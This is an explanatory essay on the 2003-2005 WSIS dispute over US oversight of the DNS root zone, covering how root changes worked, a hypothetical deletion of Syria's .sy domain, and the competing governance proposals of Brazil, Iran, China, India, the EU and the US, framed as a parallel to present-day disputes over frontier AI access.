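# The 2003 to 2005 dispute over control of the internet's root, and what it suggests about disputes over frontier AI

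## The root of the domain name system and who controlled it in 2003

The domain name system (DNS) is the distributed directory that turns internet names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a short file that lists every top-level domain (.com, .br, .ir) and the servers responsible for each one. In 2003 nobody could change that file without approval from the United States Department of Commerce. Other governments spent two years trying to end this arrangement at a United Nations summit, failed, and accepted a compromise in 2005. The United States gave up the role in 2016. The dispute is relevant again because states now contest access to frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, and in June 2026 a US order cut off foreign users of two of them.

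The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Tunisia had proposed it in 1998 at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, and its main aim was to narrow the gap in internet access between rich and poor countries. The root came up because the agenda also covered who should make public policy for the internet, and the root was the one part of the internet that a single government already supervised. Brazil, China and South Africa wanted to move that supervision to a body of many governments. Delegates from 175 countries left Geneva without agreeing on this, and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, appointed a Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) to bring proposals to Tunis.

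The delegates were fighting over oversight, meaning the authority to supervise ICANN, the California non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, and to approve changes to the root zone. The importance of that authority depends on what the root does.

### What a lookup does

The National Research Council's *Signposts in Cyberspace* (2005) illustrates a lookup with the made-up name indns.cstb.nas.edu. When a user types the name into a browser, the computer sends a query to a name server at the user's internet provider, which engineers loosely call a resolver. If the resolver has stored nothing useful, it sends the query to a root server, whose address it has from a file that an administrator filled in by hand. The root server does not hold the address for the name, so it refers the resolver to the servers for .edu. The resolver then works through the name from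 right to left, sending the same query at each step. An .edu server refers it to the servers for nas.edu, and one of those refers it to the server for cstb.nas.edu, which has the address.

Most lookups never reach the root, because resolvers store ("cache") what they learn. Whoever runs a part of the directory sets a lifetime for each entry, and resolvers discard the entry when its lifetime runs out. The root's entries last 48 hours, so a resolver that follows these lifetimes needs to query the root about .edu only once every two days, however many .edu names its users look up. APNIC's *The DNS root server system gets surprisingly few queries* (2025) estimates that only one lookup in 5,000 to 10,000 requires a query to the root. That figure is recent, but caching already kept most lookups from reaching the root in 2003.

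The root zone file that heads of government argued about was small. *DNS Root Name Servers Explained For Non-Experts* (Karrenberg, 2005) describes the version of 12 December 2004, which listed 258 top-level domains and the 773 servers that answer for them in 5,335 lines of text. At 119 kilobytes, it was smaller than the home page of the Internet Society, which published the briefing. The file had changed 90 times in a year. Registering a new .org name doesn't change it, because the .org registry keeps that record. Web pages and e-mail don't pass through the root servers. The servers hold only this list, which matters because every domain name on the internet falls under one of its entries.

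### Thirteen servers, or more than eighty

Accounts of the root servers in this period can differ without contradicting each other. Some count thirteen servers and others more than eighty, and some describe them as mostly in American hands and others as mostly abroad.

ICANN's *Public Summary of Reports Provided Under Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2003) attributes the number of root server addresses, thirteen, to a limit on message size. A DNS message sent by the quick method that nearly all lookups use could carry at most 512 bytes, and a list of more than thirteen root servers would not have fit. Most of the thirteen addresses had several machines behind them, and some operators had begun to use "anycast", in which identical servers in different cities share one address and each query goes to a nearby copy. Karrenberg, chief scientist of RIPE NCC, the European address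 registry that ran one of the thirteen, counted more than 80 sites in 34 countries in December 2004. Most of the sites were outside the United States.

Twelve organisations ran the thirteen root server addresses, because VeriSign, the American company behind .com, had two. Three were arms of the US government (NASA, the Defense Department's network information centre and the Army Research Laboratory). The University of Maryland, the Information Sciences Institute in California, ICANN itself and two more American organisations had one each. Only three operators were foreign: Autonomica in Sweden, RIPE NCC in Amsterdam and the WIDE Project in Japan. So American organisations ran ten of the thirteen addresses, although most of the machines were abroad. This American majority was inherited from the system's early years. According to a draft FAQ by RSSAC, ICANN's advisory committee on the root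 servers, there were seven root servers from 1987 to 1991, all in the United States.

VeriSign generated the file that these operators published, producing a new version once or twice a day. Until 2002 it loaded the file on one of the public root servers, known as A, and the other twelve took their copies from there or from a shadow machine. During 2002 the operators moved to a "distribution master" that ordinary users cannot reach. It shares a secret with each root server so that the server can verify where its copy came from. ICANN reported no interruption for users during the switch, and concluded that the source of the file could move without harm to the internet. A set of contracts kept the root where it was in 2003, since the engineering did not tie it to one place or company.

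### One change, step by step

Suppose a government wants to move its country-code domain (ccTLD), the two-letter domain assigned to its territory, from the university that has long run it to a new national registry. The steps below follow IANA's *Procedures for Handling Requests by ccTLD Managers to Change Nameservers* (2003). IANA is the name for the clerical work of maintaining the root zone and the address records, which ICANN staff did under a US government contract.

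1. The domain's manager fills in a template and e-mails it to IANA, which opens a ticket.
2. IANA staff write to the domain's listed administrative and technical contacts to confirm that both agree. If the request names a new manager, and not just new servers, staff also evaluate the handover itself, a step that IANA included in slides for domain managers in June 2006.
3. Staff test the new servers for correct and consistent answers. If every server is to change at once, they may ask for a staggered move so that the domain does not vanish from parts of the network.
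4. IANA submits the request to the Department of Commerce, with a copy to VeriSign. The ticket's status becomes "OPEN-DOC", after the department whose turn it is to act.
5. Commerce sends its approval to IANA and VeriSign.
6. VeriSign edits the root zone, and the new version goes out through the distribution master. IANA queries the root servers to make sure that they have it, then closes the ticket.

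The US Commerce Department took no part in the technical checks, but it had to approve the changes. Routine server changes needed its approval just as contested changes of manager did, which irritated people who had no objection to American policy itself. In July 2005 the network engineer Randy Bush complained on a mailing list that a server change for an African country's domain had to go through the department (quoted in a reply by Ashworth, 2005).

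ICANN's own complaint was about VeriSign. Staff passed requests along by hand, and a few times clerical errors had put wrong data into the root zone. VeriSign also had a commercial interest in what the root contained, since every new top-level domain was a possible rival to .com. ICANN therefore proposed in 2003 to edit the root zone itself, with the Commerce Department keeping its approval role more or less unchanged.

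### Where the authority came from

The US government had formally controlled the root for five years when WSIS opened. Before that, the arrangement depended mostly on one person, Jon Postel. As a graduate student in Los Angeles, he began keeping a list of the network's host names and addresses under contracts with the Defense Department's research agency, and he continued after moving to the University of Southern California. His accumulated duties came to be known as IANA. From 1991 to 1998 he informally controlled the root zone, while Network Solutions, a company VeriSign bought in 2000, carried out the changes.

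By then the internet had become commercial, and in 1997 the Clinton administration decided to privatise the management of names. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, set out the plan in *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually known as the White Paper. It called for a new non-profit corporation, based in the United States, with a board from around the world. A few commenters had suggested the United Nations or the International Telecommunication Union instead. NTIA rejected this, as it thought neither national governments nor intergovernmental organisations should take part in managing names and addresses, although each government would keep authority over its own country-code domain.

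The same principle should have ended US control, and NTIA wrote that it would. It hoped to finish the handover before 2000 and gave 30 September 2000 as an "outside" date. This commitment was weak because the date held only if the new corporation was operating stably, which the US government would judge, and because the White Paper was a statement of policy that, as NTIA noted, had no force of law. ICANN was formed that autumn, signed a memorandum with the Commerce Department on 25 November 1998, and received formal recognition from NTIA as the corporation the White Paper had called for. The September 2000 date passed without a handover.

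Meanwhile the department had gained formal power over changes to the root zone. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Amendment 11 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1998), which took effect on 7 October 1998, Network Solutions had to ask a US official for instructions in writing before making or refusing any change. The official had ten working days to reply. The fullest account of why the company agreed is *Political Oversight of ICANN* (Mueller, Klein and colleagues, 2005), a briefing that the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, wrote for the Tunis meeting. It reports that Network Solutions faced an antitrust suit from Name.Space, a firm that wanted to add new top-level domains, and gave up its authority over the root to shield itself. According to the briefing, the government was also motivated by competition, not by the security of the internet,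 and wanted room to set up ICANN and break a monopoly on domain registration.

Mueller and colleagues listed the means of US control as they stood in November 2005:

- The memorandum with ICANN, by then in its sixth version and due to run until 30 September 2006. It set out tasks and milestones for ICANN, and with renewals every one to three years it kept the corporation, in their words, "on a short leash".
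- The IANA contract, which ICANN held at a price of zero and without competition. It covered the clerical work and gave ICANN no power to change the policies behind it.
- The cooperative agreement with VeriSign, under which the company ran the distribution master and one of the root servers.
- The claim of "policy authority" over the root zone, which rested on Amendment 11 to the VeriSign agreement.

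Mueller and colleagues were not neutral observers, since they thought that control by one government lacked legitimacy and wanted ICANN free of it. But their central claim, that the government exercised its power over the root through VeriSign and not through ICANN, agrees with the wording of Amendment 11. The memorandum got most of the attention because it had an expiry date, but Commerce could therefore have let it lapse without losing any of its authority over the root. The other three elements depended on one another, and Mueller and colleagues expected them to be very hard to change. They thought the executive branch might not even be able to surrender the policy authority without Congress.

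The extent of this power is less clear. As written, Amendment 11 is closest to a veto, since it requires VeriSign to get approval before making a change. *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone*, an opinion piece on CircleID, takes the broader view that NTIA could bypass ICANN and send VeriSign its own instructions. The clause neither clearly grants that power nor rules it out. Because ICANN and VeriSign were both American corporations with government agreements, a determined administration would probably have got its way even without winning the legal argument.

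### Deleting a country

In November 2005 the journalist Declan McCullagh asked Axel Pawlik, managing director of RIPE NCC, what would happen if the Bush administration accused Syria of fostering terrorism, decided to invade, and demanded the removal of Syria's domain, .sy, from the internet.

If VeriSign removed the entry for .sy from the root zone file and published the new version, almost nobody would notice at first. Resolvers would still have the addresses of the .sy servers stored, and each would keep using them until 48 hours after it last fetched them. If those fetches were spread evenly over the two days, about half of the resolvers would lose .sy on the first day and the rest on the second. Some names would last longer, because a resolver that has stored the address of a Syrian organisation's own server goes straight to that server until that entry also expires. The resolver would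 then query the root and receive the answer that .sy does not exist. It would store this answer for a time too, so putting .sy back would not restore every name at once.

Every name ending in .sy would then fail, including those of ministries, universities and banks, and so would all e-mail to .sy addresses. The names would fail abroad and also inside Syria, unless Syrian providers had loaded the missing entry into their own resolvers, which would restore the names only within the country. Syria would still be connected to the internet. Syrians could read foreign sites, a Syrian newspaper with a .com name would stay up, and anyone who knew the numeric address of a machine in Syria could still reach it. The deletion would have seriously harmed Syria, whose public services used the domain, but it would have fallen well short of cutting the country off.

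The root server operators were the possible obstacle to a US order. The title of McCullagh's post, *Root server operator says he'd ignore Bush administration overreaching on domains* (2005), overstates what Pawlik said. Pawlik did not believe that the US government would be so stupid as to give the order, thought that the internet community would dislike it, and added, "I'm not sure it would be carried through." On the separate question of a US veto of a domain that ICANN had approved, he thought the operators would probably side with ICANN.

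An operator that wanted to resist could easily keep publishing the previous day's file. No technical barrier prevented this in 2003, because the root zone carried no digital signature that would have exposed an old or altered copy. Operators outside the government also faced little legal constraint. ICANN still considered its formal agreements with them unfinished, and a columnist on CircleID compared the operators to a herd of cats that might scatter at any time.

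But one operator's refusal would have had little effect. A resolver generally picks whichever root server responds fastest and tries another only if it gets no reply. An answer that .sy does not exist counts as a reply, so the resolver would have stopped there. If RIPE NCC alone had refused, Syrian names would have worked for lookups that reached its server and failed for the others. If all three foreign operators had refused, ten of the thirteen addresses would still have carried the shortened file. American companies and universities would also have had to refuse for the order to fail completely.

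A milder version of the threat would fail for the same reason. In *Updates to root zone access and redesign of updates* (2025), a discussion among DNS engineers, Steve Crocker relayed the argument that Washington could make the three root servers run by its own agencies ignore queries about Russia's .ru. Resolvers would then just ask the other ten. An altered root zone file is the real danger, and the engineer John Levine worries more about a US order to delete Iran or Russia from it than about a rogue operator. Operators would find it harder to resist such an order than in 2003 in one way. The root zone has carried digital signatures since 2010, and they expire after about two weeks, so an operator that kept using an old copy would soon give answers that many resolvers reject. On the other hand, Levine notes, many networks now keep their own copy of the root.

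The operators now state in their *FAQ* that they are neutral between states and that requests to block a country or a top-level domain "may be politely declined or ignored". They also promise to publish IANA's root data complete and unmodified. These commitments protect a country when a government pressures the operators one by one to remove its domain. But if the domain has already been deleted from the official file, the promise to publish that file unmodified would commit them to publishing the deletion.

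## The case against oversight by one government

The challengers based their case on a text that the United States had also accepted, the Declaration of Principles that governments adopted on 12 December 2003 at the end of the Geneva summit. In paragraph 48, governments called the internet "a global facility available to the public" and agreed that its international management should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with the full involvement of governments, companies, civil society and international organisations. This was still common ground in September 2005, when WSIS's *Chair's paper* (2005) opened with the same wording. Paragraph 49 divided up the roles and gave public policy to governments. In paragraph 50, they acknowledged that they disagreed about the existing institutions and asked the UN Secretary-General for a working group to "investigate and make proposals for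 action, as appropriate".

In diplomacy, "multilateral" normally means that several governments act together. Many people outside government preferred "multistakeholder", meaning that companies, engineers, civil society and governments run something jointly, with no group holding sole authority. The Internet Governance Caucus, a coalition of civil society groups at the summit, insisted on a "fundamental difference" between the two. The existing arrangement, in which one government's commerce department approved every root change, was neither, so both camps could attack it, though they disagreed about what should replace it.

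### The working group's finding

Annan announced the WGIG on 11 November 2004, after open consultations that drew more than 250 people. It had to define internet governance, identify the public policy issues involved, and work out the roles of governments, international organisations, companies and civil society. Nitin Desai, Annan's adviser on the summit, chaired the 40 members, who served in a personal capacity and on an equal footing. They included officials from Brazil, China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, as well as from Britain, Japan and Norway. The US government had nobody on the group, though a few members worked in the United States, among them the head of an information technology trade association in Virginia.

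This made it easier for the group to agree on a criticism of the United States, but it also limited the agreement's force. The US government had not consented to the finding, and the members spoke only for themselves, so it did not bind their own governments either.

The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) listed thirteen issues of the highest priority in its July 2005 report and put the root zone first. In paragraph 15, under the heading "Unilateral control by the United States Government", the group explained in one sentence that, for historical reasons, only one government takes part in authorising changes to the root zone file. The members did not accuse the United States of misusing this power. In the same paragraph they noted that the root server operators had no formal relationship with any authority, a gap that bothered governments of all kinds but received much less attention.

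Paragraph 48 turned the finding into a principle for any future oversight: "No single Government should have a pre-eminent role". The members also wanted oversight to stay out of the internet's day-to-day operation unless public policy was at stake. They could not agree on who should do the overseeing, so they offered the summit four models without choosing one.

### The complaint in the challengers' words

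Brazil made the case most bluntly, on 20 September 2005, at the third and last scheduled preparatory meeting for Tunis (PrepCom-3). Afonso (2005), in *Brazil's statement*, forwarded the full text to a civil society mailing list. The delegation conceded that the network was highly available and very stable, but objected to a "lack of legitimacy", because "only one nation decides on behalf of us all". It dismissed the reply that nobody should fix what is not broken as a maxim from the assembly line, which was beside the point when governments were trying to build a democratic way of making decisions. It preferred "Things that can't go on forever, don't", a saying of Herbert Stein, an economic adviser to President Nixon.

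India criticized ICANN itself more harshly. According to WSIS's *PrepCom-2 Considers Internet Governance* (2005), Indian delegates objected in February 2005 that a vital global resource lay with a "non-inclusive, opaque organization not accountable for its actions". They also questioned why developed countries controlled all thirteen root servers.

Another complaint was about dependence on the United States. Governments were moving public services online, and CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reported in *No agreement on control of Web* that some of them wanted assurance that no future US policy would derail their plans. The Syrian scenario reflects the same worry. A government could object that only American restraint prevented the deletion of its domain, even if it did not expect that to happen.

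Other governments could advise ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), but the Working Group on Internet Governance's *Background Report* (2005) notes that the committee had no power to decide anything. The working group was also split over whether there were clear rules on how far a state's sovereignty extended when its country-code domain changed hands.

Mueller and colleagues supplied the most detailed criticism. They pointed out that American control was seven years old, only about half as long as the internet had been growing as a public, commercial network, and that American users were by then a minority. The Commerce Department negotiated with ICANN and VeriSign in private. No procedure governed what it put into its memorandum with ICANN, and the memorandum followed US policy on privacy, competition and trademarks. They thought that US oversight added nothing to the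 technical security of the system, and that the US invited other governments to demand a special role by keeping one for itself while warning them against "government intervention".

Critics could also point to the recent case of .xxx, a top-level domain for adult content. ICANN had been about to create it when the Commerce Department, under pressure from religious groups close to the Bush administration, intervened to delay it. Brazil also cited .xxx as an example of missing accountability. The episode was evidence that US domestic politics could influence decisions about the root through the department, though delaying a new domain is far less drastic than deleting a country's existing one.

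The challengers had little other evidence about past conduct. In September 2005 the African Group (2005), negotiating for the continent's governments, proposed a paragraph expressing "our appreciation for the way in which this task has been handled". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, objected in the WSIS Executive Secretariat's *Compilation of Comments Received on the Report of the Working Group* (2005) that the WGIG had assumed, without documenting it, that the existing bodies had failed to respond to other countries' needs.

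The objection is fair, but it doesn't answer the strongest version of the argument, which is that one government shouldn't hold this power even if it has never abused it. A country whose ministries and banks will depend on a domain name has to consider future administrations as well as the current one. However, this version supports much less than the rhetoric suggested, because it is a reason to take the power away from one government but doesn't show that a group of governments should have it.

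### An intergovernmental body

Three of the WGIG's four models would have given the power to such a group. The other, model 2, would have created no oversight body and given governments at most a stronger advisory committee inside ICANN.

| | Model 1 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Global Internet Council, anchored in the UN | International Internet Council | Global Internet Policy Council, which appoints an Oversight Committee |
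| Who sits | Governments from each region; companies and civil society advise | Governments lead; companies and civil society advise | Governments lead; companies and civil society observe |
| What passes from the Commerce Department | All its international functions | The "corresponding functions" where national interests are at stake, especially over ICANN and IANA | Supervision of ICANN, without any operational or management role |
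| What becomes of ICANN | It reforms and answers to the Council | It stays, with a host-country agreement | It becomes a "World ICANN", led by the private sector and linked to the UN, with a host-country agreement |
| What becomes of the GAC | The Council replaces it | It may become redundant | Governments keep an advisory role |

A host-country agreement is a treaty-like arrangement between an organisation and the state where it is based. UN agencies have these agreements, which protect them from interference by the host. With such an agreement, ICANN would have stayed in California with some protection from American law and policy.

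Model 1 is the clearest example of how the change would have worked. IANA would still receive a request, check it and test the servers. It would then wait for approval from the Council instead of the Commerce Department, but only for decisions with some political content: adding or deleting a top-level domain, creating a new generic one, or handing a country-code domain to a new manager. Routine server changes would presumably need no outside approval, since the WGIG wanted oversight kept out of daily operations, and this would have removed a real irritation.

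None of the models includes a voting rule, the detail that matters most to a country that fears deletion. If the Council decided by majority, a country with few friends would be vulnerable to its neighbours as well as to Washington. If it decided by consensus, several dozen governments would have a veto instead of one. No country could then be deleted against its will, but any member could block a new domain it disliked, and all other decisions would be harder to reach.

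### What the governments wanted

The governments that are usually grouped as the challengers asked for different things. WSIS's *Proposals on Internet Governance* (2005), which lists the texts that delegations submitted at PrepCom-3, has nine entries, none of them for China, India or South Africa.

Brazil's delegates called three of the four models worth implementing. They didn't name the three, though model 2 is the obvious one to leave out. They wanted a global forum with the power to decide, and said people would see a forum without that power as a "kindergarten". Ten days later, Brazil (2005) proposed a forum that would be a "space for dialogue", linked to the United Nations, and would make recommendations. The delegation was also less attached to rule by governments than its speeches implied. Melo (2005), in *Brazil supports international forum to discuss internet governance*, reported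 that Brazil offered as a starting point its own internet committee, where society had taken part in decisions for ten years.

Iran made the most specific proposal. Its *Follow-up Arrangements* (2005) combined models 1 and 3 into a UN council with authority over additions to and deletions from the root, IP addresses, new generic domains and the handover of country-code domains. A reformed ICANN would answer to the council, which companies and civil society could advise. Iran's delegates copied the WGIG's oversight principles almost word for word, but without explanation they replaced the first, which barred any single government from a pre-eminent role, with "Governments should have a role in relation to international Internet governance." The new wording shifts the emphasis from limiting one state to giving all states a role, and would not by itself have ruled out the American role.

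China said the least about the root. In February 2005 its delegates argued that governments should take the lead and spoke of a "new world information order". At the Tunis summit, Vice Premier Huang listed "government guidance, multi-player involvement" among the principles that internet governance should follow (Huang 2005, *Statement from China*). He put more weight on every country's right to choose its own social system and on fighting online activity that endangers national security. He did not mention ICANN or the root zone. China's leaders seem to have cared less about who approved changes to the root zone file than about general acceptance that governments come first.

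India's delegates called ICANN opaque, but they also wanted a "light regulatory hand". At PrepCom-3 India proposed a mix of the four models, with decentralised policy-making, active private companies and more competition. Its firmest point about the root was a narrow one, that a country's own domain is vital infrastructure for its economy. The government was milder still at home. When a member of the Parliament of India asked whether the government planned to wrest control of the internet once ICANN's memorandum expired, the minister began his reply by describing ICANN as an internationally organised non-profit and a public-private partnership.

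South Africa is the hardest of the five to place, because it tabled no text of its own and the continent negotiated as a bloc. Lyndall Shope-Mafole, who chaired its presidential commission on the information society, sat on the WGIG. But South Africa is not among the 21 countries listed at the Dakar meeting where ministers agreed on *Africa's Common Position on Internet Governance* (African ICT Ministers, 2005). The ministers treated a World Internet Council as a final step that could not be reached at once. For the time being they wanted a stronger GAC, international management of the root servers, and copies of the servers in Africa. The bloc's text at PrepCom-3, the *African Common Position on Internet Governance* (2005), kept to this gradual approach and aimed at "internationalized multi stakeholder oversight".

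Many of these governments cared more about money than about the root. Internet providers in remote countries paid the full cost of the international circuits that linked them to the main networks. Under the old telephone system, the payments had run the other way. The WGIG's background report cites an International Telecommunication Union estimate that a net total of some $40 billion flowed from developed to developing countries between 1993 and 1998. That income was disappearing as calls moved to the internet. Rwanda, in its comments to the WSIS Executive Secretariat, named connection costs, local content and languages as its main concerns, and said that countries more or less had to take part in the internet's development before they could take full part in governing it.

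In model 1, the council's remit covered connection costs, spam, privacy, cybercrime and the negotiation of treaties, as well as root changes. This breadth was part of its appeal to poorer countries, since moving the approval of root changes from Washington to New York or Geneva would not by itself have made a connection in Kigali any cheaper. The breadth also frightened people who cared about free speech.

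### Censorship by committee

The main objection to an intergovernmental body was that it would give censoring governments a say over everyone's internet. In ALAI's *Report 4 from Geneva WSIS Prepcom*, an observer at the preparatory talks thought that some governments hoped to gain new ways to monitor or block content, for example through national control over the registration of internet addresses. The way the talks were run gave this fear some support. When Human Rights in China, a campaigning group, applied for accreditation to PrepCom-3, China prevented a vote on the application, according to *China blocks open discussion at WSIS with procedural maneuvering*, a press release from FIDH, an international human rights federation. Even accredited observers could speak for only about forty-five minutes in every six working hours, according to the chair's own account, WSIS's *Report on the Work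 of Sub-Committee A* (2005). Companies and civil society groups could reasonably doubt that an "advisory capacity" would give them much influence in a permanent council run the same way.

Later evidence supports this. In 2009 China asked for intergovernmental talks to replace the Internet Governance Forum, which came out of the summit. CircleID's *China Calls for End to Internet Governance Forum* (2009) quotes Jeremy Malcolm, a critic of the forum, who thought China had a good point about its weakness. He also observed that China alone had openly opposed internet rights and principles as a theme for a main session.

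The risk of censorship counts less against moving the root than critics of the move assumed, because the root is a poor tool for censorship. Whoever controls it can add or remove a whole top-level domain but can't take down a single newspaper's site under .com, and China filtered foreign sites at home without any say over the root. In 2005 the clearest recent case of objections to content affecting a decision about the root was the proposed .xxx domain, and the pressure there came from Washington. A council limited to root changes would have had few chances to censor, apart from refusing new domains.

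The objection is much stronger against the wide remit of model 1 and the Iranian text. A body that writes global rules on cybercrime and security, with China and Iran among its members and human rights groups at best advising, could do real harm even without authority over the root. WGIG members recommended that security measures should never violate human rights, but none of their three councils had a procedure to enforce this. Even civil society groups that wanted to end US control called model 1 "unworkable" in the WSIS Civil Society Internet Governance Caucus' *Response to the WGIG Report* (2005).

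### The European Union's new cooperation model

The European Union looked for a position between the two camps. EU ministers had already spoken of a "new co-operation model" in June 2005, in terms vague enough to alarm nobody. They wanted it to build on the existing partnership of public and private bodies. At the end of September, with PrepCom-3 deadlocked, Britain tabled a more definite version on behalf of the member states, the European Union's *Proposal for addition to Chair's paper Sub-Com A internet Governance* (2005). Governments would be involved "at the level of principles" in five matters:

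1. a fair and efficient global system for allocating blocks of numeric internet addresses;
2. procedures for changing the root zone file, specifically for inserting new top-level domains and changing the managers of country-code domains;
3. contingency plans to keep the crucial functions of the DNS running;
4. a way to settle disputes by arbitration, based on international law;
5. the rules that apply to the DNS.

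A separate forum would exchange information and good practice and would have no oversight tasks. The new model would not replace the existing institutions, and governments would stay out of daily operations.

The US delegation could have proposed most of this. The exception was the second item, which gave other governments a part in the procedure that the Commerce Department controlled alone. The fourth also mattered, because it would have given a country in Syria's position a place to complain under law that was not American. CORDIS described the proposal as a political shift by the Union, which had until then supported the American wish to keep total control. The challengers had been mostly developing countries, some of them authoritarian, and now the United States' closest allies agreed with them that the arrangement had to change. David Gross, the State Department official in charge of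 the American side, said he was "deeply disappointed". The British presidency said the proposal was meant to help the two extremes reach agreement.

The proposal did not make clear what it would create. CORDIS reported that the Europeans wanted an intergovernmental body, but the text doesn't name one or specify its members, seat or method of deciding, and it mentions neither ICANN nor the Commerce Department. "At the level of principles" could mean that governments would write general rules and leave ICANN to apply them, in which case the department's approval of each change might or might not continue. It could also mean that governments would rule on contested cases. The fifth item, rules for the DNS, could cover almost anything. The arbitration clause doesn't specify who could bring a case or whether the loser would have to comply.

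A full charter proposed in the last days of a deadlocked meeting would probably have failed. But because the European text was vague, the Americans could read it as leaving room for UN control, while the governments that wanted UN control could not count on getting it. The Europeans also proposed two separate processes, one to create the forum and one for the "transition" to the new model. They set no date for the transition and did not tie it to the forum, so governments could set up the forum and let the transition stall.

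### Taking governments out

Mueller and colleagues agreed with Brazil that a single government's power over the root was a problem, but they rejected its remedy of bringing in more governments. They thought it was probably better to end the American government's role and make ICANN accountable by other means, which they called "de-nationalizing" it.

The argument rests on a distinction between narrow oversight, the supervision of ICANN and its management of names and numbers, and broad oversight, the authority to set global policy on everything from spam to privacy and intellectual property. No formal mechanism for broad oversight existed in 2005, and building one would have needed long negotiations. Narrow oversight already existed in the US government's own contracts. Most of those would have been hard to change, but Washington could amend its memorandum with ICANN fairly easily. Negotiating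 both kinds of oversight together made both intractable. It also let American opponents of reform present the choice as between a free internet and one run by the United Nations, although a government was already supervising ICANN.

They saw three reasons why governments should not have the last word on narrow oversight. First, the internet is global, and dividing it among some 200 territorial states would damage what made it useful. Second, a consensus of governments is a poor stand-in for the public interest, because the elections, courts and newspapers that hold politicians accountable at home are weak or absent in international bodies, where states mostly protect their own power. Third, foreign ministry officials don't know enough about the subject to decide it without the participation of engineers, companies and users. The second reason is the strongest because it applies to democracies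 as well as dictatorships, so it would hold even if no censoring state took part.

In practice they proposed to use the memorandum between ICANN and the Commerce Department. The department would write a set of conditions into it, and once ICANN had met them the memorandum would lapse with no government body to replace it. The conditions, which they took from the civil society caucus, were:

- full and equal representation of all groups on ICANN's board;
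- clear and predictable rules for its decisions;
- independent audits of its finances;
- a way to appeal against its decisions;
- a host-country agreement that would free it from inappropriate US policies;
- compliance with international agreements on human rights, privacy and trade.

As its proponents acknowledged, this plan would not have ended the department's power over root changes, which rested on its agreement with VeriSign rather than on the memorandum. Mueller and colleagues hoped that this power would matter less once the department could no longer use the memorandum to steer ICANN's policies. That may be right for questions such as privacy rules, where the department's influence ran through the memorandum, but it would not help a government that fears its country's domain will be deleted from the root. Of the proposed remedies, this one went furthest in principle, yet it would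 have left in place the power that WGIG members had put at the top of their list.

It also faced the objection that ICANN would answer to nobody. Mueller and colleagues raised this themselves, since their plan did not settle who would enforce the reforms or judge whether ICANN had carried them out. If the reforms failed, the board's existing biases could become permanent, and ICANN could abuse its fees and its power over the domain name industry with no one to stop it. They called ICANN's earlier attempts at independent review "abject failures" and thought some governments might never accept a private ICANN as legitimate.

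Their conditions are also in tension. With no government in charge, accountability would rest on ICANN's internal reforms and on "applicable law", which for a Californian corporation meant mostly American law in American courts. A host-country agreement is meant to loosen the hold of that law. The more it protected ICANN from Washington, the less a wronged registry or user could do to ICANN in court. The appeal process could make up for this only if it worked, and they had just explained that it never had. An agreement could avoid the problem by protecting ICANN from political orders while leaving contract and competition law in force, but by November 2005 nobody had drafted those terms.

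In its August 2005 response, the WSIS Civil Society Internet Governance Caucus had suggested a smaller step that needed no new institution. It asked the US government to declare that it would never cause a top-level domain to be removed from the root, or transferred to a new manager, without explicit approval. For a country-code domain, the government responsible for it would have to approve. Such a declaration would have directly addressed the Syrian scenario and required almost no concession from Washington, but any later administration could have withdrawn it. The caucus therefore also asked the United States to negotiate a binding agreement with other governments on the principles for running the system.

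## The US case for keeping its oversight

The US government set out its position on 30 June 2005 in a four-paragraph statement, NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005). Michael Gallagher, who ran NTIA, presented it the same day at a wireless industry conference, near the end of a talk mostly about broadband and radio spectrum. Over the next five months, officials and their allies argued that the DNS had to stay stable, that it already worked, and that the US government had not misused its power over the root. They credited private companies with the internet's growth and warned that a UN body would bring in censors and slow decisions.

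### The four Principles

The main refusal comes in the opening paragraph, where NTIA wrote that the United States would take no action that might harm the operation of the DNS and would "therefore maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root zone file. That conclusion follows only if giving up the role would endanger the DNS, and NTIA gave no argument that it would. The promise to take no harmful action might have reassured a country that feared its domain would be deleted, but it falls short of the declaration that civil society groups requested in August. The promise concerns the DNS as a whole, which would run well without Syria's .sy, and it does not require a country's consent before its domain is deleted.

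On country-code domains, NTIA acknowledged that governments have "legitimate public policy and sovereignty concerns" and committed the United States to working with other countries to address them. This was the main concession, but the 1998 White Paper had already recognised each government's authority over its own domain. NTIA offered no procedure for addressing these concerns, so the Commerce Department would continue to approve every server change for .br.

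The US could have offered more without giving up much. The commentary in CircleID's *The US Department of Commerce, the DNS Root, and ICANN* distinguishes adding a domain to the root, which gives someone a monopoly over a name, from changing the servers of an existing one. The commentator thought that registries should be able to change their servers whenever they liked, unless the request was technically broken. Changing a domain's manager would still have been difficult, especially in an unstable country where the overseer had helped to cause the instability.

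In the third Principle, the United States endorses ICANN as "the appropriate technical manager" of the DNS and commits to continued oversight of it. The CircleID commentator noticed that NTIA used the word "technical" in all three sentences, and took this as a snub to ICANN's policy work, which he estimated at 90% of its people's effort. Michael Palage wrote to a mailing list of domain registrars that the statement had worried him on first reading, but that on a second he saw it as reaffirming American support for ICANN (Palage 2005, *DOC will not cede control over ICANN*). Both readings are plausible, because the paragraph protected ICANN from rivals but did not grant it independence.

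Finally, NTIA encouraged further dialogue on internet governance with everyone concerned, in "relevant multiple fora", because no single venue could cover the whole subject. This implicitly ruled out a single global council, but the United States could still accept a new discussion forum later without contradicting itself.

### From a promise to leave to a reason to stay

NTIA had also invoked stability in 1998, but as a condition on how the government would leave. The White Paper's first principle, which Berkman Center's *The Principles of the White Paper* reproduces, was that the US government "should end its role" in a manner that kept the internet stable. In 2005 stability became the reason for staying, and NTIA set no date for a handover and no test that ICANN could pass to bring one about. The Associated Press reported that the Commerce Department would keep control whether or not ICANN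 met the conditions the department had earlier set for giving it up.

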